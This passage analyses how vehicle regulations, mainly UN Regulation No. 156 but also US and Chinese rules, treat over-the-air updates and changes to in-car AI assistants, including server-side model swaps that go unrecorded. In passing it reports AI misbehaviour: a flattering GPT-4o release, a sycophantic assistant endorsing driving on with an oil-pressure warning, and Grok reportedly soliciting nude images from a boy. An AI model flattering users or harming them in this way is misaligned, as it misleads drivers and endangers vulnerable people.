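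For the steering update, the carmaker would send the altered pages of the approval file with the new acceleration value. Because the old tests stopped at 2 m/s², the authority would require new ones. A technical service would drive an updated car through bends at up to 2.5 m/s² and report whether it still met Regulation No. 79. If it did, the authority would issue a certificate with a new extension number, the date and the reason for the extension. The carmaker would then change the RXSWIN and complete its register.

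In a case like this, the authority doesn't automatically receive the update's code or the carmaker's internal assessment, but it can request records under Regulation No. 156. It also has access to software and algorithms when it checks that production still matches the approval. The EU regulation requires checks on factory samples at least every three years unless a more specific rule sets another interval. According to IGARR's *EU* (2022), a summary of changes to the approval rules, the EU has made the arrangements under Regulation No. 156 part of these production checks.

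The fault-code correction would go through a much shorter process. The carmaker would record that it affects no approval and send it out, and the authority might never look at it. This is sensible for most updates, since a modern car gets many and few affect anything a regulation covers. But if the carmaker wrongly puts an update in this group, the authority would find out only from an audit, a check on production, or a problem on the road.

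Updating registered cars raises a further legal problem. An extension changes the approval of the vehicle type, but a registered car also needs permission under national law to be on the road. In a presentation, Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, separated these two areas of law and called for countries to harmonize their rules so that updates affecting an approval could reach registered cars. In that scheme, the carmaker updates the cars only after the authority grants the extension or new approval.

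### What the owner learns, and what happens if installation fails

Before an OTA update installs, the carmaker must be able to tell the vehicle's user the purpose of the update, any changes to vehicle functions, how long the update will take, which functions will be unavailable during that time, and any instructions for installing it safely. The purpose may include whether the update is part of a recall. Afterwards, the user must be able to learn whether the update succeeded, what it changed, and whether the manual has changed too.

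For the steering update, a notice might state that lane keeping now works in tighter bends and that installation takes 25 minutes, during which the car cannot be driven. One notice can cover a group of similar updates.

Regulation No. 156 requires informing the "vehicle user" about an update, but it does not require the owner's consent. It defines "vehicle user" broadly, to include drivers, owners, fleet managers' staff, authorized technicians and the carmaker's own employees. If a workshop installs an update that changes the steering, informing the technician may be enough, and the owner may not hear about the change.

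The car must have enough power to finish the installation and, if necessary, recover from a failure. If installing the update while driving might be unsafe, the carmaker must prevent the car from being driven until the update is complete. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, meaning a mode without unreasonable risk. For lane keeping, a safe state could mean that the assistance is off, a warning is on the screen, and the driver steers normally by hand.

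The requirement to restore applies only when an installation fails. It does not cover new steering software that installs correctly but then pulls too hard in the rain. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o had the same kind of fault, since the release went smoothly. The carmaker can still withdraw bad software, but it would probably have to send another update and put it through the same assessments.

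### When the rules apply in the EU

The EU has introduced the requirements in stages. The Vehicle Certification Agency lists these stages for vehicles in unlimited series, the category for ordinary mass-produced models.

| From | Vehicles that must comply | Only if the maker's updates affect approved characteristics after registration? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2022 | Newly approved types | Yes |
| 7 July 2024 | Newly approved types | No |
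| 7 July 2026 | All new complete vehicles | Yes |
| 7 July 2029 | All new completed vehicles, which more than one company builds in stages | No |

The rules have applied to new approvals of small-series vehicles and special-purpose vehicles such as ambulances since July 2024, and to existing approvals since July 2026.

The condition attached to the 2026 date leaves a gap. If a carmaker still builds a model approved before July 2024, and its updates to registered cars of that model affect only the entertainment system and nothing under type approval, those cars appear to fall outside the requirement. The carmaker could then change an assistant on the center screen often without needing an approval for its update process.

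### The 2025 and 2026 amendments

The original regulation let carmakers choose whether to use RXSWINs. In November 2025, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments adopt these rules, made them mandatory for software updates after registration through amendments known as the 01 series. The vote was 42 in favor and none against, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. Under a later proposed interpretation, a carmaker needs an RXSWIN for each approval that it assesses during an update, unless it plans no updates to the system in question.

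Such amendments come into force unless enough countries object within six months, according to a European Commission (2025) proposal on the EU's voting position. The EU then publishes them in its Official Journal to make them part of its own approval rules. An amendment to another regulation, adopted at the same November session, took effect on 4 June 2026, so the 01 series probably did too.

Authorities and carmakers also use a non-binding interpretation document that explains what evidence can demonstrate compliance. It makes auditors in different countries more likely to accept the same evidence. The UN working party on automated and connected vehicles (GRVA) approved a revision in January 2026 to match the 01 series, and the World Forum had it on the agenda for its June session. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the revision covers how carmakers assess the effects of updates after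 registration, document them and notify users, and it refers to ISO 24089.

Writing RXSWIN provisions into the regulations for individual systems is harder. A UN task force had a draft of such provisions by August 2017. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* describes the current proposal, which would amend 13 regulations, including those for braking, steering, emergency braking and automated lane keeping. Carmakers would have to tell the technical service which hardware and software influence a system's performance. The steering testers in the example would then know exactly what they had tested and could tell whether a later version was different.

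The proposal also covers cars that are no longer in production, since a carmaker may want to update the steering years after it stopped building a model. It would let the carmaker apply for a separate approval for the software in registered cars, without unnecessarily repeating tests. A carmaker seeking an extension for such cars would not have to declare the model's production finally discontinued.

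Carmakers are not convinced that every regulation needs such provisions. At a February 2026 meeting of the UN working party on noise and tires, a representative of OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, doubted that they would add value and warned of circular references to Regulation No. 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). France, which had presented the plan, acknowledged there was no specific deadline but asked that the work be done in a timely way and mentioned similar efforts in the EU.

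OICA's objection about circularity is reasonable. Regulation No. 156 defines an RXSWIN by reference to an approval under another regulation, so the other regulation should not simply refer back to No. 156 for its own definition. Drafters can avoid this problem, as the 2026 proposal does by taking its definitions from a separate UN resolution. The RXSWIN provisions seem most useful for systems whose performance depends strongly on software, such as steering, and least useful for parts like tires. Industry opinion has also varied. Zastrow's 2021 presentation listed adding RXSWINs to the relevant system regulations as a step toward updating registered cars.

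GRVA discussed the proposal in September 2026 but did not adopt it, and asked for an amended text as an official document at its next session. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* lists several revisions. Under one of them, the regulations on automated lane keeping and driver assistance would no longer require compliance with the 01 series, which would leave fewer cross-references of the kind OICA criticized.

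Governments also disagree about who should issue SUMS certificates. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the carmaker's SUMS and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems for assessment and enforcement. In March 2026 it proposed that the same authority should do both. The United Kingdom replied that a SUMS covers a manufacturer's whole organization, and that the change would have huge consequences for companies that get approvals from several authorities. It suggested keeping the use of a single authority voluntary in the short term and improving the exchange of information. By May, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had submitted a joint proposal on the subject, and in September the expert group was still reviewing the arrangements. The question matters because authorities don't review most updates individually, so an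 authority that approves a car based on another country's certificate is relying on an audit it did not carry out.

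## Which changes to an assistant escape that review?

An approval authority rarely sees a change to an assistant before drivers do. When a carmaker installs a change in the car as a software package, it must assess and record the change, but it needs approval only if the change affects something that a UN regulation covers. If a company makes the change on a server instead, Regulation No. 156 probably doesn't apply, though this is open to argument because it depends on two short definitions.

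### What counts as software, and what counts as an update

UNECE defines software as "the part of an Electronic Control System that consists of digital data and instruction". A software update is a package that upgrades such software to a new version, even if it only changes the configuration parameters. A change to an assistant therefore counts as a software update only if the thing that changes belongs to an electronic control system and the change arrives as a package.

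Regulation No. 156 leaves "electronic control system" undefined. Regulation No. 79, on steering, uses the same term for units that work together to perform a vehicle control function. A steering computer qualifies by that standard, but the computer behind the entertainment screen might not. The guidance for auditors is broader. *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), from the Indian test agency ICAT, covers India's version of the regulation and reproduces text from the UN expert group on software updates. That text gives the radio as an example of a system that an update may target, and map data as an example of content that carmakers update regularly. If a radio counts, an assistant on the same computer should count too. The UN has been revising its guidance in 2026, so some details may change.

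The condition that a change must arrive as a package excludes many more changes. Suppose the carmaker deletes the line in the system prompt that makes the assistant ask which light the driver means. If the prompt is a file in the car, the deletion changes the configuration of the car's computer, so it is a software update. The carmaker must assess it, record it and make a notice available. If the prompt is a file on the carmaker's server, nothing is sent to the car, so the condition excludes the change. The assistant stops asking in both cases, and the driver can't tell which file was changed.

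Several other provisions are written for updates that are installed. The user must be able to learn about an update before its "execution", which means installing and activating a downloaded update. The carmaker must also check the car's hardware, its power supply and its ability to recover from a failure, none of which makes sense for a change on a server. The drafters could have covered servers, since the same expert group produced Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, at the same time, and that regulation lists threats to the servers that support cars on the road. Regulation No. 156 has no equivalent. ICAT asks carmakers to explain what happens in the vehicle when an update fails, with "no need to include the back end".

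UNECE defines an OTA update more broadly, as "any method of making data transfers wirelessly". Read alone, this would cover a new model on a server as soon as its first answer reached the car, but it would also cover every song a passenger streams. The definition makes sense only if "update" keeps its narrower meaning of a package that installs a new version.

### The five kinds of change under these definitions

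The table shows how the narrower reading applies to each kind of change, assuming that the assistant's computer in the car counts as an electronic control system.

| | Change | Is it a "software update"? | Must the carmaker record it? | Must the owner be able to learn of it? | Does an authority see it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An OTA update adds access to a vehicle function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it affects a type-approved system |
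| 2 | A new model goes into the car | Yes | Yes, perhaps once for a whole series | Yes | Hardly ever |
| 3 | A new model replaces the old one on the server | Probably not | No | No | No |
| 4 | Someone edits the system prompt or a filter | In the car, yes. On a server, probably not | Only in the car | Only in the car | Hardly ever |
| 5 | The assistant retrieves or remembers something different | Yes if the carmaker sends a data file to the car, otherwise probably not | Only the data file | Only the data file | Hardly ever |

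**(1) A new vehicle function.** An update that lets the assistant open the glove box must be recorded but does not need approval, because no UN regulation includes a test of who or what may open a glove box. The notice to the user must cover changes to vehicle functions, so this is the change an owner is most likely to hear about.

**(2) A new model in the car.** According to ICAT, "parameters" in paragraph 7.1.1.8 refers to the values that describe a system's type approval, so a language model's billions of new parameters do not count. In the nine-item record, the carmaker could truthfully enter that the update affects no type-approved system, changes no approval parameter and needed no approval. It would also confirm that the update passed its tests. According to ICAT, those tests are meant to ensure that the update works as intended, and it is mainly up to the manufacturer to decide how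 much testing is enough.

ICAT suggests that a carmaker that regularly sends the same type of update to a system without type approval could fill in the record once for the whole class. Its example is map data that always has the same fields and format and arrives in the same way. A monthly language model update could also meet that description, because each file has the same format and delivery route. But the reasoning behind the shortcut doesn't apply to it, because a new model can change the answer to any request, while a new map changes the roads on the screen.

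**(3) A new model on the server.** No package reaches the car, so the regulation doesn't require the carmaker to record the change or tell anyone about it. The driver may notice this change more than many installed updates.

**(4) An edited system prompt or filter.** Whether the edit is reviewed depends on where the file is stored. If a carmaker stores its instructions in the car and a developer stores its own on a server, the two could make identical edits and only the carmaker's would be reviewed. This gives companies another reason to keep prompts and filters on servers, where edits are already quicker and cheaper.

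**(5) Different retrieval or memory.** A corrected owner's manual that the carmaker sends to the car resembles the map example. The same correction made on a server probably falls outside the review. When a driver teaches the assistant that "the reading light" means all the cabin lights, the car may store new data, but nobody has issued a new version of anything.

Users can easily miss a notice even when one is required. ICAT explains that the information need not appear in the car as long as users can get it, for example on the web or by post. An owner who authorizes updates once need not be notified of each later one.

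Updates that another company controls are harder to classify. In a country that applies Regulation No. 156, the Google Assistant app that a GM car receives through the Play Store would seem to meet both conditions, because it is a package and installs on the car's own computer. But the regulation places its duties on the vehicle manufacturer, and the steps that ICAT reproduces are for updates "under the control of the vehicle manufacturer". GM does not set the schedule for Google's rollout. A carmaker in that position can keep a record only if its contract obliges the developer to report each release. An assistant that runs on the driver's phone through Android Auto is even less likely to be covered, since the phone isn't part of the vehicle.

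### A broader reading

The text gives some support for including server-side changes. Under paragraph 7.1.1.10, the carmaker must identify any function that an update adds or alters after registration, and paragraph 7.1.2.5 requires a record of every update. Neither paragraph is limited to type-approved systems, and ICAT confirms that "each update" includes those to systems without type approval. The industry has accepted this in principle. In *Current status on the interplay of AI, vehicle safety and responsible AI*, slides that look ahead to a 2024 workshop, Serafino Abate wrote for Volvo Cars and the manufacturers' association OICA that any updates to systems on the market must follow the carmaker's SUMS procedures.

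One can argue that this also covers software on a server, because a system is defined as a set of components that implement a function, wherever those components are. If a model on a server selects which lamp to switch off and a controller in the car switches it off, the two together implement voice control of the lights. The model is then part of the system's software, and loading a new model onto the server upgrades that software. The regulation is also meant to keep track of changes to cars after sale, and a company could easily avoid it if moving the software out of the car were enough to escape it.

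The argument from purpose is good, and it will get stronger as more functions depend on servers, but the wording of paragraph 7.1.1.10 is against it. The paragraph concerns what "a software update" will do, not every change in function. So someone first has to show that an update took place, which brings back the question of the package. An authority might get further through the SUMS audit, where a carmaker has to demonstrate its procedures to the authority's satisfaction. An auditor could ask what the carmaker does when its assistant's server changes.

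Even if an authority adopted the broader reading, the carmaker would have to record server-side changes but not seek approval for them. Any update to the vehicle must be recorded, but approval is required only if the update affects something the authority approved. Under the steps in ICAT's manual, a carmaker can proceed without contacting the authority if its update doesn't affect any approved system's compliance.

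Paragraph 8.1 of Regulation No. 156 requires the carmaker to notify the authority of every modification of the vehicle type that affects its "technical performance". The regulation treats vehicles as the same type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential design of their update process. A new assistant delivered through the old update process therefore does not change the type, so paragraph 8.1 does not require the carmaker to report it.

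A record still has some value because it fixes a date and a version, which investigators can use after a crash. Authorities are also supposed to audit a sample of the records periodically to check carmakers' decisions. But an auditor who picks the entry for a new model will find its purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it passed its tests. None of the nine items requires a description of how the assistant's answers changed.

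### Why an assistant usually has no approval to lose

The UN regulations behind a car's type approval set tests for brakes, headlamps and seat belt anchorages, but none sets a test for an assistant's conversation. A carmaker checking whether an update invalidates earlier test results therefore usually has none for the assistant.

Abate divides uses of AI by whether they are relevant to type approval. Driver assistance, automated driving, steering and brakes are relevant, while infotainment, speech recognition and comfort functions such as heated seats are not. This classification comes from the industry, which benefits from it, but it matches the structure of the regulations.

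Two approval regulations do apply to the computer that runs the assistant. Regulation No. 10 limits the electromagnetic interference its electronics may cause, and Regulation No. 155 requires the carmaker to manage cyber risks across the whole vehicle. Changing the assistant's AI model normally doesn't affect interference. Cybersecurity is more relevant because an attacker might use the assistant to send commands to the car, so a carmaker that gives the assistant new functions should update its risk assessment. But that assessment covers only attacks, not cases where the assistant misunderstands its own driver.

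### How an assistant can end up without a safety rating

Carmakers also follow engineering standards, which could in principle require new tests where the UN regulations don't. ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for functional safety, deals with harm from malfunctioning electronic systems. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they imagine a failure in a particular driving situation and rate severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal), exposure from E0 (practically never) to E4 (more than 10% of driving time), and controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (hard for most drivers to control).

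The standard combines the three ratings in a table that gives the same result as adding them. A total of 7 gives the lowest Automotive Safety Integrity Level, ASIL A. Totals of 8, 9 and 10 give ASIL B, C and D, with stricter requirements at each level. A total below 7 gives QM (quality management), which means the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. If any rating is zero, the hazard needs no safety level.

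Engineers might rate a sudden loss of headlights on an unlit road at S3, E3 and C2:

3 + 3 + 2 = 8, or ASIL B

If they thought most drivers would fail to cope, they would rate controllability C3, which would raise it to ASIL C. A reading light that goes out by mistake hurts nobody, so its severity is S0 and it gets no ASIL rating.

The level applies to the hazard, and engineers then decide which parts of the car have to prevent it. Suppose the lighting controller rejects any command to turn off the headlights while the car is moving. The engineers can assign the ASIL B requirement to the controller and leave the assistant at QM, as long as a fault in the assistant can't disable the controller. This is sound engineering, because nobody knows how to show that a language model meets ASIL B, and a simple rule in the controller is much easier to verify.

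The QM rating also removes the assistant from the safety process. ISO 26262 requires companies to analyze the impact of changes to safety-related parts and repeat the affected work. A QM assistant has no safety requirements of its own, so a carmaker can replace its model without repeating any safety checks under the standard. This is acceptable as long as the hazard analysis still describes the car. If the analysis assumed that the assistant could control only the cabin lights, and a later update lets it control the door locks, the QM rating depends on an assumption that is no longer true. A team that treats the update as an entertainment feature may never reopen the analysis.

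ISO 21448 is in some ways a better fit for mishearing "reading light", because it covers foreseeable misuse and systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. A language model that picks the wrong lamp hasn't broken down. But the standard is aimed at functions that need to perceive their surroundings through complex sensors and algorithms, such as emergency braking and automated driving, and a carmaker could reasonably conclude that an assistant is not one of them. Even within the standard's scope, a hazard needs no further work if it causes no harm or if drivers can generally control it. The standard requires companies to keep watching for problems after release, but only for functions to which they apply it.

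Neither standard does much about harmful words. If an assistant agrees that it's fine to drive home with an oil-pressure warning, the electronics have worked as intended. A hazard analysis could rate the situation as controllable because the driver is free to ignore the advice, but that rating would overlook people's tendency to believe a sycophantic model.

A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it includes interactions with AI elements that are outside the vehicle but can affect its safety, directly or indirectly. A model on a server could therefore fall within it, so the specification is broader than Regulation No. 156 in this respect. But it applies only to safety-related systems, so an assistant that engineers have rated QM would probably fall outside it too.

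### When control of the car changes the answer

Giving an assistant access to vehicle functions can bring it closer to the approved systems, depending on the function. Access to the glove box or seat heating raises no approval question, but access to the headlights does, because Regulation No. 48 covers how a car's lamps are installed and how they switch on and off. Access to power windows may also raise one, since Regulation No. 21 restricts when a window without an automatic reversing device can close. An assistant that could start a lane change or adjust the following distance would involve driver assistance under Regulation No. 171, where the approval also covers how the driver and the system interact.

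ICAT explains that an update "affects" an approved system when it requires an extension or a new approval, so the assistant's access to the system doesn't by itself determine whether the update affects it. If the headlights already accept requests from the touchscreen, and the assistant sends the same requests through the same channel, the carmaker can argue that the lighting system performs exactly as it did in the original tests. That argument fails if the update creates a way of turning off the headlights that the approval documents exclude or don't describe. Two carmakers could reach different conclusions about similar features because they wrote their approval documents differently.

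Paragraph 7.1.1.5 does at least require the carmaker to have a process for finding which other systems depend on the updated one, and ICAT extends this to every system that has an interface with it. An installed update that connects the assistant to the lights should therefore lead the carmaker to examine the lights.

However, this examination applies only to updates, and the assistant can change without one. Suppose that a carmaker adds voice control of the lights in March, using a model that engineers have tested thoroughly, and an authority agrees to the change. In September the developer replaces the model on its server, and the new one picks the wrong lamp ten times as often. The list of functions and the lighting controller are the same, and nothing new has been installed in the car. On the narrower reading, nobody has to review the assistant again. If the new model runs in the car,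 the carmaker must repeat its assessment, but it can again find that the lighting system hasn't changed. The review covers the permission to control the lights much better than the model that uses it.

Lighting is also missing from the UN's current plan to connect software versions to individual approvals. None of the 13 regulations that GlobalAutoRegs lists in the proposal covers lamps. The omission may be temporary, because in April 2024 France gave the UN working party on lighting a list of its regulations relevant to software updates, according to UNECE's document list for Regulation No. 156.

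### The UN's work on AI in vehicles

Since 2020 the UN's vehicle regulators have also discussed AI as a separate subject. An early discussion paper, Digital Watch's *Paper on artificial intelligence and vehicle regulations*, listed infotainment among the prominent uses of AI in cars, but the later work has concentrated on driving.

In June 2024 the World Forum adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It recommends that companies validate AI systems before deployment, and that an update to an AI function should not "significantly modify certified functions" unless those functions are recertified. The update recommendation fits the steering example well because a maximum sideways acceleration is part of a certified function. An assistant outside type approval has no certified function to modify, so a company could replace its entire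 model and still follow the update recommendation.

The document also has little legal force. It started as a draft resolution, but by March 2024 the working party had retitled it as guidance to reflect its level of maturity. Canada and the European Commission thought even an endorsement was unnecessary, while OICA wanted one as a first foundation for further work.

The considerations did not solve a practical problem for approval authorities. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in November 2024 that several UN regulations, including those on steering and braking, require a functional safety assessment, but the UN had no framework for assessing AI within a safety-critical system. In March 2025, the United Kingdom and Germany proposed an expert group on AI. UNECE's *AI* (2025) explains that they did so because manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed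 safety-critical functions, and authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies had developed it.

The group's scope has since narrowed. The 2025 proposal referred to "automotive safety systems", but revised terms of reference, which the World Forum adopted in March 2026, limit the work to "regulated automotive safety systems", as UNECE's *AI informal group* (2026) records. The European Commission questioned whether the revision would still meet the needs of a number of countries. Sweden supported it but noted that someone would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess AI.

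The list of uses shrank as well. In spring 2026 the drafts covered driving functions, such as perception, planning and motion control, and a few others, such as monitoring the driver and occupants. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report of the April meeting, mentions an objection to including adaptive front lighting. At a London meeting in early June, the experts limited the section on uses to driving functions and removed a section on "other use cases", according to UNECE's June report of the same title. None of GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of these drafts mentions a conversational assistant. The closest is a contribution from OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA, which included natural language processing in its definition of AI but put perception, planning, motion control and driver assessment at the top of its list of uses.

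This is a pity, because the group's catalogue of risks describes assistants rather well. The April version listed 23 risks across five stages, from specifying an AI system to monitoring it in use. They include insufficient test coverage, "blackbox" behavior and concept drift, in which conditions change until what a model learned no longer holds. In March, experts had asked for the catalogue to address the impact of software updates. The United Kingdom proposed adding poor management of changes to AI and poor management of the companies that supply it. A carmaker faces both risks when its developer replaces a model on a server. If the final document keeps its present scope, though, it will deal with these risks only in regulated safety systems.

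UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* might not help much with server-side changes even if its scope were wider. It takes some of its recommended practices from ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and Regulation No. 156, under which an assistant can have no safety rating and a server-side change can go unrecorded.

The World Forum did not adopt the draft at its June 2026 session. UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) described it as "not finished", and the Forum gave the group another year, with a formal document due in June 2027. At the same session, the Forum adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles. These take effect in January 2027 and require audited safety governance, continuous monitoring and data recording, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN regulators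 are evidently willing to require monitoring after sale for self-driving software, but they have not extended this requirement to AI assistants that talk to the driver.

The draft's scope could still change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a July proposal would rewrite the draft to state which uses of AI it covers and to distinguish different ways of using it. The experts discussed the scope again that month and scheduled another meeting in Tokyo for late October. The World Forum met from 17 to 20 November 2026, and as of 19 November GlobalAutoRegs listed no decision on AI from that session.

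## How do the United States, China and Japan handle the same changes?

Two changes to the same car make a fair test of each country's rules. In March, an OTA update adds voice control of the car's lights, including the headlights. In September, its assistant gets a worse model on the server. Under the UN rules, the carmaker must at least assess and record the March update, but the September model swap probably leaves no record.

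### The United States: a defect has to show itself

An American carmaker can release the lights update without asking anyone. Federal safety standards apply to a car until its first sale. Standard No. 108 covers lamps, and No. 101 requires the headlamp control to be within reach of a belted driver, but neither forbids adding a voice control. After the sale, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 bars manufacturers from knowingly making inoperative any equipment they installed to meet a standard. Headlights still work if the assistant can switch them off, so this rule probably doesn't prohibit the update either.

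That leaves the law on defects. The 1966 Act defines a defect broadly, to include defects in a car's performance as well as in its parts or materials. A manufacturer must act on a defect if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. In 1975, in a case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes foreseeable misuse by owners. What counts as significant depends partly on how much the failed part matters to safety, so a few cars losing their lights on the highway could be enough to establish a defect, even though a thousand errors with reading lights would not be.

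The same definition leaves out most harmful speech. If Grok did ask a boy in Toronto for nude pictures, the harm had nothing to do with an accident. Bad advice about an oil-pressure warning is harder to classify. An engine that seizes in traffic can cause a crash, but a carmaker would argue that the driver chose to keep going.

Once a manufacturer decides that its cars have a safety defect, it has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It must then notify owners and fix the cars free of charge. These duties also apply when the fix is an OTA update. NHTSA made this point in a letter to Tesla in October 2021, after Tesla, without filing a recall, had changed how its Autopilot driver assistance detected emergency lights. The agency can also examine the fix. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add Autopilot safeguards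 by OTA update, and four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the safeguards were adequate. It noted that updated cars had crashed and that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

The model swap fits more easily under American law than under Regulation No. 156, because the 1966 Act concerns how the car performs and doesn't depend on an update package. NHTSA's 2016 guidance on automated safety technologies treats software, including updates installed later, as vehicle equipment. Software that connects an outside device to the car can also qualify in some circumstances. A server-based model that operates the car's lights is arguably covered.

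In practice, NHTSA would struggle to find the fault. It relies mainly on complaints, crash reports and data from manufacturers. An owner can report that the headlights went out, but wouldn't know that the developer had changed the model that morning. If the developer restores the old model the same evening, nobody can reproduce the failure the next day. The carmaker would still have to report a safety defect it knew had existed, but it may never have learned that the model had changed.

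### Passenger Play and Boombox

NHTSA has twice acted against entertainment features that Tesla introduced by OTA update, and the two cases went differently.

Tesla's Passenger Play feature let people play video games on the center screen while the car was moving. Tesla had allowed this only in Park but, according to NHTSA, lifted the limit in December 2020. In December 2021, after an owner's complaint and press coverage, the agency opened a preliminary investigation covering about 580,000 cars. Within days, Tesla agreed to send another update that locked the games while the car was in motion.

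Boombox, also released in December 2020, plays music and other sounds through a speaker on the outside of the car. Electric cars use that speaker to warn pedestrians at low speed, as federal Standard No. 141 requires, and Boombox could drown out the warning. Tesla recalled about 579,000 cars in February 2022 and disabled the feature in Drive, Reverse and Neutral. In April it recalled about 595,000 because Boombox still worked when the Summon function was moving the car without a driver.

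NHTSA could point to a written standard that cars with Boombox no longer met, but it had no such standard for Passenger Play and would have had to prove an unreasonable risk if Tesla had resisted. A fault in an assistant's conversation would resemble Passenger Play. The second Boombox recall also shows that an interlock rule covering the normal driving gears can still miss an unusual mode.

Both features had been in customers' cars for about a year before Tesla withdrew or restricted them. A model on a server might change several times in that period.

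NHTSA's voluntary 2013 guidelines on driver distraction cover tasks that drivers perform by looking and touching, but not by voice. They recommend that glances away from the road average no more than two seconds and total no more than 12 seconds per task, and that carmakers block video and typed messages while the car is moving. NHTSA planned to cover portable devices next and voice interfaces after that. It proposed the portable-device guidelines in 2016, but by 2025 it had issued nothing on voice. The existing recommendations may apply to an assistant that displays long written answers, but they don't apply to one that only talks, even though Strayer's study for the AAA Foundation found that voice tasks distract drivers too.

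### China's vehicle regulators: file first

China also relies on recalls, but a carmaker needs the government's permission, called product admission, before it can sell a model. In February 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which handles admission, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which runs recalls, issued a joint notice on OTA updates. It concerns connected cars with combined driver assistance, which both steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. About 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have it, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

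*MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, by the law firm CMS, describes four routes for an update.

| What the update does | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File the update with the regulators before release |
| Changes a main technical parameter | Obtain a product change permit, then file |
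| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Obtain a permit under the admission rules |
| Removes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars at once |

The main technical parameters are the values that a carmaker declares when it applies for admission. The notice added new ones on driver assistance, parking, OTA updates and "human-computer interaction". Since most of the others concern driving, "human-computer interaction" may cover only how the driver and the driver-assistance system communicate, and not the AI assistant. If so, a lights update changes no parameter and the carmaker only needs to file it.

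Even filing goes beyond UN Regulation No. 156, which lets a carmaker keep the record of an update that affects no approval in its own files. In China, two government bodies know about such an update before drivers get it. SAMR evaluates the filings and inspects update methods, partly to stop companies from using updates to hide defects. Carmakers in China must also get the user's confirmation before installing any update, while Regulation No. 156 requires only that they inform the user.

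A mandatory national standard, GB 44496, adds technical requirements modeled on Regulation No. 156. It has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, and from 2028 it will also apply to types already on sale. Like the notice, it concerns software that a company installs in the car, so probably neither covers the September model swap.

China bars carmakers from letting the user or the system's own logic switch off driver monitoring, under *市场监管总局 工业和信息化部关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (2025), a notice on recalls and advertising from the same two regulators. A carmaker would therefore break this rule if its assistant switched off monitoring in response to a voice command, even one it understood correctly.

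The February 2025 notice also requires carmakers to report crashes that occur while driver assistance is in use within 48 hours, or within 24 if someone is hurt or the case attracts wide attention. A carmaker would not have to report a crash that happened after an assistant turned off the headlights if the driver was steering unaided. The penalties are modest. According to CMS, the notice sets none of its own, and under the general recall rules a company faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan if it fails to file required information or a recall plan and then ignores an order to correct this.

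### The response to the Lynk & Co crash

After the headlights of a Lynk & Co Z20 went out on a highway in February 2026, the company sent a fix to its cars within a day but did not formally recall them. Experts told Caixin Global that it should have, for transparency and to assure owners that the cars were safe. The February 2025 notice strongly supports their view, because it requires any update meant to remove a defect to go through the recall procedure. Lynk & Co called its update an optimization. If companies can choose that label themselves, they can decide whether the regulator investigates the cause and checks the remedy. A recall need not have delayed the fix much. American carmakers, for example, can send an update first and file the report within the five working days.

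The crash did not prompt all the regulation that some press reports attribute to it. MIIT published its draft on physical controls on 12 February, 13 days before the crash, and the standard on door handles dates from January. Internet Info Agency (2026) nevertheless wrote in March that the authorities responded to the crash by introducing standards that kept physical controls and limited the power of intelligent systems over critical parts.

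The February draft, which is aimed at touchscreens, would revise the mandatory standard on the symbols for controls and indicators. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that month that it would require physical controls for the turn signals, the windows, the activation of driver assistance and other functions, so that drivers can use them without looking. AutoTechInsight's *China plans to mandate physical controls for specific vehicle functions* gave 1 July 2026 as the date it was expected to apply to newly made vehicles. It may have been delayed, since it does not appear in an October survey of the year's new vehicle rules in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* (人民日报海外版, *工信部等四部门印发新规征求意见稿*, 2026).

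On 10 October 2026, MIIT, SAMR and the public security and environment ministries released a second draft that goes further, proposing new tests for "innovative designs". The draft is open for comment until 10 November and covers virtual controls, door handles, reclining seats and "new human-machine interactions", according to Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026).

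None of the published accounts of this draft mentions voice control, and the drafters evidently had screens in mind. 钛媒体's *多部门拟规范汽车采用虚拟操纵件替代传统物理按键的产品* reproduces the passage on virtual controls, which gives touch keys and pressure-sensitive keys as examples, followed by "etc." On new interaction systems, 唐 (2026) reports in *进一步加强汽车产品创新设计等管理 四部门征求意见* that carmakers must assess how entertainment screens, large displays and complex head-up displays affect driving safety.

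The open-ended "etc." could still matter if regulators counted speech as a virtual control. Carmakers would then have to test voice commands for accidental activation and clear feedback, and assess those for lights and wipers in every kind of driving. These tests would cover the Z20's fault quite precisely. The draft also requires a physical control for the same functions, which would not have kept the Z20's headlights on but should have given the driver a quick way to restore them.

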